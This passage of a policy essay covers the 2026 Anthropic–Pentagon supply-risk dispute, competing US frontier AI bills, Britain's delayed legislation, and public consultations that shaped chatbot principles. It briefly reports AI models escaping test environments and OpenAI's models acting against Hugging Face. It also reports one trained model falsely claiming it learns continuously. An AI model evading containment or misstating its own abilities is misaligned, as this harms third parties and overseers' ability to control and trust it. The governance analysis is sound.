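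On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported the request. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

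### Should a company be able to veto a military use?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that the president and the American people should decide, "not unelected tech executives". He had a point, because voters can remove a president who uses the armed forces recklessly but not Anthropic's chief executive. A company that can withhold its technology because it fears mass surveillance can also withhold it because it dislikes a particular war, even one that Congress has approved and most voters support.

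A supplier's limits could also be dangerous in an emergency. A commander under attack should not have to wait for a company's approval, but Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders telling him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in operations.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports much of Trump's agenda, and he backed the government in the appeals court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company keeping control over lawful uses when the military depends on it as a supplier.

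This is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on its own terms and buy from someone else if a company refuses them, but a weaker reason to punish the company. Anthropic could not stop the military from using another developer's model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department replace Claude. The argument would be stronger if only one company made a suitable model, or if every company that made one refused the same use, because company executives would then be setting defence policy in practice. But Hegseth himself had said the department had many other vendors to choose from.

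### Should the government be able to punish a refusal?

Anthropic's side has a democratic argument too. Congress passed the two supply-chain laws to let the executive branch keep saboteurs out of government computer systems, and neither law requires AI companies to accept every lawful use of their products. If officials can use these laws to penalise a company for refusing a use, they can impose a policy that Congress never voted on. Other companies may then accept terms they think are dangerous, or keep their criticism to themselves.

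At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would protect the military from an unsuitable product without damaging the company's reputation. The government's best reply is that the department also depends on contractors, who might build Claude into systems it relies on. This could justify keeping Claude out of those systems, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from using it in unrelated work.

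Anthropic may have chosen the wrong limits even if the government should not have punished it for them. A company's right to refuse also gives the public little protection. If Americans relied on it to protect them from AI surveillance, their protection would depend on private emails between a chief executive and an under secretary. The Pentagon can turn to a less cautious supplier, and Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its own terms. The company could also have changed those terms at any time, as it did that same month with its promise to pause development.

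An "any lawful use" clause restricts the government only as much as the law does. Congress could require a person to approve every lethal strike, or limit how agencies use AI to combine and search data about Americans. Those limits would apply whichever company supplied the model, and voters could hold their representatives responsible for them. Congress could also rewrite the supply-chain laws to specify whether refusing a contract term counts as a security risk. The judges had to decide only whether the government had treated Anthropic lawfully, not whether the military should use autonomous weapons or whether the government should use AI to watch its own citizens.

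## Elected legislatures and frontier AI: three bills in Congress and Britain's delayed bill

By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law on how safe a frontier model must be. By September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced development until federal safety rules were in place (Fortune, 2026, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*). Britain's governing party had promised binding rules in 2024 but had not delivered them.

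### Three bills and one regulator

Three proposals had become the main contenders in Congress by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them for Transformer, a newsletter that favours stronger AI rules. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over who tests the models and how much the government decides:

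| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who sets the standard | Mostly the developer, as there are no binding federal safety standards | The government, when it approves or refuses a model | The government |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
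| Who can stop a release | The government can block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The Commerce Secretary can block a model |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, while the other two bills would let the government block a model's release. The difference matters most when officials are unsure. Suppose a regulator has spent six months examining a model and still cannot decide whether it is too dangerous. Under a licensing system the model stays off the market, whereas under the other two bills the company can release it unless the government blocks it.

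The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before public release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which seems to describe what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could also require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

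Whether the government or private organisations should run the tests depends partly on staffing. In comments on an earlier blueprint for federal testing, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a requirement to test models is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. But it also noted that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. A private assessor might also be lenient with a developer in the hope of being hired again.

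A developer could probably go to court over a decision made under any of the three bills. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally lets companies challenge a federal agency's final decisions unless Congress rules that out. A judge can overturn a decision that is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", but would not usually make a new judgment about whether the model was safe. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). People who thought a release too dangerous would find it harder to sue, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show a concrete injury of their own, and a small increase in everyone's risk of catastrophe may not be enough.

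Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is timing. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. In 2026, less than five months passed between Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's first Critical rating. But the regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, so a much shorter delay might leave it with tests that nobody was ready to run.

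### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. The draft covered developers with revenues above $500 million and would have made them let CAISI-licensed organisations audit them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the draft's preemption of state law a "non-starter". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

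On 23 July, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It kept the audits and incident reports and placed heavier duties on larger developers. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a dangerous model's development or deployment. The bill's preemption of state law was also narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

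Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that after the Hugging Face incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models and pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September. Trahan's later revision does not override any stronger state laws. It has also lost the formal support of Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

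Obernolte had presented uniform national rules as a way to avoid a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Preemption was the benefit a federal law offered Republicans who disliked regulation, so removing it probably made the revised bill harder for them to support. Keeping it would have lost votes among Democrats and conservatives such as Roy.

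### Anthropic's rival draft

In October, Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays these details and adds that developers could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would have overridden some state laws.

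Because of the word "imminent", officials who shared Omar's objections in the invented case could not have stopped Ruth from releasing the model. The 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass poisoning is foreseeable but hardly imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was.

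Anthropic replied that its bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Keeping the power to block models narrow also has a legitimate purpose, since officials had recently had two of the company's models taken offline without publishing a reason. But Anthropic would have been writing the limits on a power that had just been used against it. After the backlash, it promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

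### Why licensing needs a statute

An official licensing system would need a law, because an executive order cannot give agencies new powers. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not, because neither the Constitution nor any law passed by Congress had given him that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required agencies to point to clear authorisation from Congress before deciding questions of great economic and political significance.

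Requiring companies to get approval before releasing a frontier model would almost certainly raise such a question. The export laws that the Commerce Department used against Fable do not mention the safety of AI models, so a court might well find them too weak a basis for general licensing. The administration's best reply is that judges often defer to presidents on national security. The administration also needs no statute to make a truly voluntary agreement with a company.

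Congress could supply the missing authority. The stated purpose of *The FRONTIER Act*, a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, was federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. A statute could also pay for enough staff to do the work, set deadlines for officials and require them to give reasons.

Congress could pass a valid licensing law for AI models and still leave an official to decide how much risk is acceptable. A law requiring the Commerce Secretary to block "unacceptably dangerous" models would leave that level as undefined as the Atomic Energy Act did with "adequate protection". The Supreme Court requires Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow, but it has accepted instructions as loose as regulating broadcasting in the "public interest".

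### When a safety rule restricts speech

American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", government orders that block publication in advance. A licensing system for AI models could be a prior restraint if a model, its code or its answers count as speech. The Cato Institute flagged the June draft's implications for free expression for closer study, even though the draft focused on transparency.

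The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that the government may have more room to regulate what a program does.

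Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas, so a company's claim that they are speech looks weaker than Bernstein's. A model's answers look much more like speech, and people have a right to receive information as well as to publish it. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, that a chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has not yet settled the question.

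A regulator that refused to license a model because it could break into power stations would be responding to what the model does, whereas refusing one for criticising the president would punish a viewpoint, which the First Amendment almost never allows. The danger of a licensing law is that an official could refuse a model for its viewpoint while claiming to object to what it does.

Good procedure can reduce that danger. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of justifying a ban and allow a prompt decision by a judge. If courts treated AI licensing like film censorship, Congress would have to write similar protections into the law. Even if courts decided that models were not speech, these protections would make it harder to favour some companies over others.

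Disclosure rules raise the same problem to a lesser degree, because they force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A duty to report that a model escaped its test environment should be easier to defend, because the company would be reporting facts rather than its view of a political controversy.

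### The case for light regulation

Opponents of strict rules have a better case than an indifference to safety. Regulators tend to get the blame when a product they approved kills people, while hardly anybody notices the patients who died waiting for a product they delayed. In the invented case, the medicines save five lives a year. A 60-day review would therefore cost about 0.8 lives on average:

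5 × 60/365 ≈ 0.8.

The poison would kill one person every ten years on average. If the review permanently halved that danger, it would save one life every 20 years and take about 16 years to make up for the delay. On these numbers, Ruth has a strong case against the review, but the conclusion depends on the size of the disaster. If the model had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of helping to kill a million people, halving the risk would save 50 lives a year on average and make up for the delay within a week.

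The burden also falls more heavily on smaller developers. Rules that cost every developer $10 million a year would take 2 per cent of revenue from a company that earned $500 million, but 0.02 per cent from one that earned $50 billion. Strict regulation could therefore protect the largest developers from competition. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican sponsor, responded by focusing the July bill on the largest developers and most advanced models. That protects start-ups but leaves the same gap as California's revenue test.

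Rules written too early may also require the wrong precautions. A legislator in 2023 might have focused on chatbots' answers and paid little attention to models that break out of their test environments. Supporters of light regulation would rather start with disclosure, learn from incidents and rely on lawsuits to punish carelessness. This approach works well for frequent, limited harms, because courts and regulators can learn from each one, but badly for a catastrophe whose damages a company could never pay.

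The Pentagon had just used a law against sabotage to punish a supplier that refused its terms. People who distrust that decision have another reason to hesitate before giving the same administration control over which models the public may use.

Supporters of regulation draw the opposite lesson from the past decade. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that Congress had failed to regulate social media and had let private companies regulate themselves. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), groups as different as Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards.

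### What voters want

Polls have found broad support for AI rules for some time. In spring 2025 Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and security think tank, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two positions. Eighty per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Nine per cent wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Large majorities of Republicans and Democrats chose maintaining the rules.

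The question's wording probably helped produce that result. "Safety" and "data security" are both attractive, and a person who cares only about hackers stealing medical records would choose the same answer as one who fears human extinction. The question also mentioned slower development but not what people would lose by it. A voter who chose rules might still object if a review kept a useful medicine off the market.

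The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults a more balanced question in August 2024 and published the results the following April. It asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent chose not far enough and 21 per cent chose too far. Pew also found that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but 62 per cent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively.

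These figures suggest that many people want rules but distrust everyone who might write them. They predate the incidents of 2026, which may have made people more worried. A newer poll for Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown, according to Hashim and colleagues. But this support does not show whether people would prefer licensing to audits, or whether they would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

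### Money, the midterms and a possible veto

The AI industry's largest political group, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It is a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single national framework instead of differing state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

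On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is about a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in its first few months. Both groups claim to want a federal law, so they are partly competing over what it should say. The largest sums may also influence legislators who never face an attack advertisement, because they know that sponsoring a bill that a group opposes could bring one. Spending in 2028 will far exceed that of the 2026 midterms, according to the same issue of Transformer.

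Before the November election, Congress had seemed close to agreeing that something had to change, though not on what. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate and House leaders for a vote on their AI bill. A year earlier, the two senators had proposed a federal testing programme in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), partly to give legislators better evidence before they wrote further rules. Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act immediately, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

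In October, Hashim and Irwin described a fear among Democrats that Republicans would push through their own bill between the election and the new Congress (*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had just published six principles for legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Democrats had a reason to wait if they expected to win, because they could write a stronger law in the new Congress, but waiting also left the companies without binding federal rules for longer.

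Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats will still need Republican votes. President Trump can also veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

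A veto is plausible but not certain. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation in September. Yet his administration had already held back models through informal reviews, and the MONITOR Act would turn something similar into law. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for much of AI policy, said he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". Trump might accept a power that his officials would control but reject the deadlines, standards and court hearings that would limit how they used it.

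### Britain puts an international agreement first

A British prime minister with a solid majority faces far fewer obstacles. No president can veto a bill, and the unelected House of Lords can usually only delay one. Labour won a large majority in 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, the government had not introduced a bill, and in September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for one.

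Prime Minister Andy Burnham prioritised diplomacy instead. In a speech on 30 November, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use that position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he thought international principles should come before a British bill.

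The argument for this order is sensible. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and a model that escaped from a data centre in Texas could damage British hospitals whatever the law in Britain. A strict British law might also lead developers to release their models elsewhere first, or to stop sharing them with the AI Security Institute, which tests models with the companies' cooperation. An agreement that included the United States and China would protect people in Britain far better than a British law alone.

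But the G20 works by consensus, so any member could weaken the Compact. And it cannot make binding law, so a government could sign the Compact and later ignore it. Parliament could also legislate while ministers negotiate abroad. It could require companies that sell models in Britain to report incidents and give independent evaluators access, and Burnham could then show other governments a working example. If Britain waits, ministers and diplomats will negotiate the initial principles, and members of Parliament may get to vote only after the main choices are made.

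British voters seem to want more than that. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the UK about AI. Eighty-eight per cent thought it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

Britain's delay suggests that vetoes, filibusters and campaign money do not fully explain the lack of American legislation. Broad support for "rules" puts only weak pressure on a government, because few people vote on that issue alone and those who do may want different rules. AI companies and investors, however, know exactly which clauses would cost them money. Governments in both countries also hope that AI will bring growth. They can expect immediate complaints if a law drives investment away, but nobody may ever know if a law prevents a catastrophe.

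## Asking the public: company consultations and citizens' panels

People who answer an opinion poll give their views in seconds and rarely hear about a rule's drawbacks. Since 2023, AI companies and a few governments have consulted smaller groups in more depth. Some participants wrote and voted on principles for a chatbot. Others questioned experts and debated in small groups before giving their views, much as the residents' board in Cambridge did in 1976. Most of these exercises dealt with how AI should behave, and no organiser asked participants how much risk of a catastrophe they would accept.

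### From 1,002 Americans to a trained model

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles. A model produces pairs of answers, an AI system picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and the model learns from those choices. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, tried replacing Anthropic's principles with the public's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

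A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. It accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot tests without this filter had produced junk answers. The sample therefore left out people who take no interest in AI, although it may affect them too.

Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed a statement that an AI should report illegal activity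 because they reasoned that the model had no means of doing so. As a result, nobody voted on whether it should.

To find agreement, the researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B).

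If everyone in group A agreed with a statement but only half of group B did, it scored 0.5. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, it scored 0.72, just below the 0.723 needed to pass.

The researchers chose the cut-off to match the size of Anthropic's constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, so that the training would work and the comparison would be fair. The cut-off was not based on any theory about how much agreement is enough, so if the company's own document had been longer, less popular ideas would have become principles too.

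Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which produced 75 principles. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither became a principle because the groups disagreed about both.

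### What the public's principles changed

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, so any difference in behaviour should have come from the principles:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
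| Helpfulness, as judged by people | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, as judged by people | 0 points | 22 points |

The last two rows use the Elo scale, which chess players use to rank one another. A lead of 22 points means that people would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53 of 100 comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53.

Huang and colleagues describe the two models as equivalent on this test, although the difference was statistically significant, but only barely. The lower bias is more impressive because it appeared in every category and the model lost almost no ability.

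Individual answers show how much principles can affect a model's behaviour. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The first model refused to write a very scary story about death, apparently because one public principle favoured the response that is "least scary". When asked whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and claimed to improve continuously, while the other model correctly replied that it could not learn from its conversations. Huang and colleagues link the first model's answer to a principle about learning from mistakes, which participants had voted for without seeing how a model would apply it.

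They also had no say in what the model should do when principles conflict. If a user asks how to pick a lock, for example, being "as helpful to the user as possible" may require the model to explain, but being "least likely to be used for scams" may require it to refuse. The training process settled such conflicts. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on choosing principles for such models, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely these models follow a particular principle.

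The instructions told participants that Anthropic would use the rules to "directly instruct" its chatbot. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), the company did so in a research model but used only one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which a small internal team had written with advice from outside experts and from Claude itself. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who helps to design citizens' assemblies, criticises the company in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* for leaving out the tens of millions of people who use the model.

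### OpenAI pays for ideas, then asks about answers

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would design a democratic process for deciding what rules AI should follow, and test it on at least 500 people. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) suggested questions such as when a chatbot may give medical advice and how it should discuss public figures. The company said the results would not bind it, at least for now.

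Nearly 1,000 teams applied to OpenAI's grant program. The ten winners tried video discussions, voting tokens that let people express how strongly they felt, and software that looked for proposals both sides of a divided group could support. One team produced guidelines on subjects including vaccines, and each guideline had the support of more than 72 per cent of Democrats, independents and Republicans. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) also reports some problems. People recruited online were often more optimistic about AI, and several teams found that opinions changed frequently, even from day to day. In one team's sessions, a small group always objected to any restriction on what an assistant could answer, so a majority vote left them with rules they strongly opposed.

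OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to bring public views into its models. In 2025 the team recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained their choices. The researchers had picked requests on which people might reasonably disagree.

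OpenAI compared these preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches people's preferences. As OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges, the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly for that reason.

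Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political material for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted to allow political material tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI refused because it feared large-scale political manipulation. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI put this off until it had done more research.

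The refusal is defensible, because a participant who ranks four answers to one request has no reason to think about what happens when millions of people make the same request. But OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which ones to act on, without checking with participants that it had understood them. It also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to its most fundamental rules.

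### Meta's weekend discussions

Meta has put more effort into getting people to talk to each other. Its Community Forums use deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organisers survey a group, give its members balanced information, let them discuss it and question experts, and then survey them again. The method is meant to show what the public would think if it had time to consider a subject.

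Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on generative AI in October 2023 with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The polling company YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About 4,000 of those who were interested received an invitation, and 1,545 took part over a weekend. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same two surveys as the participants but joined no discussions. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the lab.

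Participants considered 38 proposals about chatbots, with arguments for and against each. They met by video in small groups, where software managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet people to talk. The organisers measured support for each proposal before and after the weekend, rather than seeking a consensus.

One of the clearest results was about chatbots remembering past conversations. In the United States, support for using these conversations without telling the user fell from 44 to 34 per cent. But 78 per cent of Americans and 88 per cent of Spaniards were in favour if the chatbot told users and let them see and delete their history. People were much less keen on chatbots that might offend them.

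Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the forum with influencing the company's notices about data use, its approach to memory and its decision to give AI agents a more neutral style by default. The page describes an "overwhelming consensus" for using past conversations as long as users know about it. That description is fair, but the proposal that also let users delete their history won more support in all four countries. The forum's influence is also hard to check because Meta does not explain what it would have done otherwise.

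A year later, Meta held another forum on how AI agents should personalise their services and interact with users. *Community forums*, a copy of Meta's list of these events, records 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

### Panels outside the companies

Governments and campaigners have run their own exercises, usually with fewer people. Belgium's panel brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends in early 2024, while the country held the presidency of the Council of the EU. The government asked them for a general vision of AI's place in Europe, and they discussed work and education, among other subjects. Their report went to ministers as advice on the EU's future priorities. It came too late to affect the AI Act, because negotiators had agreed on the text in December 2023.

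In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked the public a narrower question, which was how AI could help to protect people from false information. It sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers, and about 450 people joined an online discussion. Participants often complained about fraudulent advertisements with faked celebrities. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required online advertising platforms to verify their advertisers' identities and could make them share liability for victims' losses. Audrey Tang, digital minister during the discussion, has credited it with helping to shape these measures. Legislators had other reasons to act against fraud, so the discussion may have mattered less than Tang's account implies. But the participants had a specific problem to consider, and the ministry was ready to write a law.

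In November 2023 the British group Connected by Data recruited 11 members of the public to follow the events around the first AI Safety Summit, where governments and developers discussed the dangers of frontier models, including catastrophe. The panel called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members. The panel had no official role in the summit, and no government had promised to respond.

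### The question nobody put

Participants in Anthropic's consultation and OpenAI's 2025 consultation decided how a chatbot should behave. Those in Meta's discussed privacy, personality and romance. The Belgian, Taiwanese and British panels considered more than how chatbots behave, but their organisers did not ask them to set a limit on catastrophic risk or decide whether a company should release a particular model.

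The organisers knew that these questions mattered. When OpenAI announced its grants, it wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But it limited the programme to how models behave, because it could test two versions of a chatbot's behaviour against each other. The Collective Intelligence Project complains in *Alignment Assemblies*, a page about its public consultations, that only a small share of the people affected decide when to release models and "what constitutes appropriate risk".

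The project's June 2023 exercise with OpenAI came closest to asking about acceptable risk. A representative sample of about 1,000 Americans spent two weeks choosing which concerns about AI mattered most. They voted on 136 statements, 44 of which they had written themselves, according to Citizens.is, the website of an Icelandic group that develops public participation tools. The five most popular statements all came from participants. Six people then discussed the results with OpenAI, which had agreed to be a "committed audience", according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*.

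The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any specific danger. They also worried about misuse and about people relying too heavily on technology they do not understand. The report recommends that OpenAI monitor the effects of its models after release and show that it enforces its rules on acceptable use.

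Ranking dangers is different from deciding how much danger to accept. A participant who expects to see over-reliance every day might rank it above biological weapons for that reason, and still want a far stricter limit on biological weapons. To learn whether the public would side with Ruth or Omar, the invented advisers, an organiser would have to describe the benefits, give a probability of disaster and ask people whether they would go ahead.

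### How much power did participants have?

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American official who had worked on urban programmes, published a "ladder of citizen participation" with eight rungs. The lowest two are manipulation and therapy, where officials pretend to involve people while trying to win them over or cure them of their complaints. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, where citizens may hear and be heard but cannot make officials follow their advice. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, where citizens have a real share of the decision. Most of the AI exercises belong on the consultation rung.

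Ovadya and colleagues drew on Arnstein's ladder, and on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, to create the Democracy Levels framework. It tracks how much of a decision a company or government has handed over to a democratic process. The framework could apply to the release of a model as follows:

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The chief executive decides alone |
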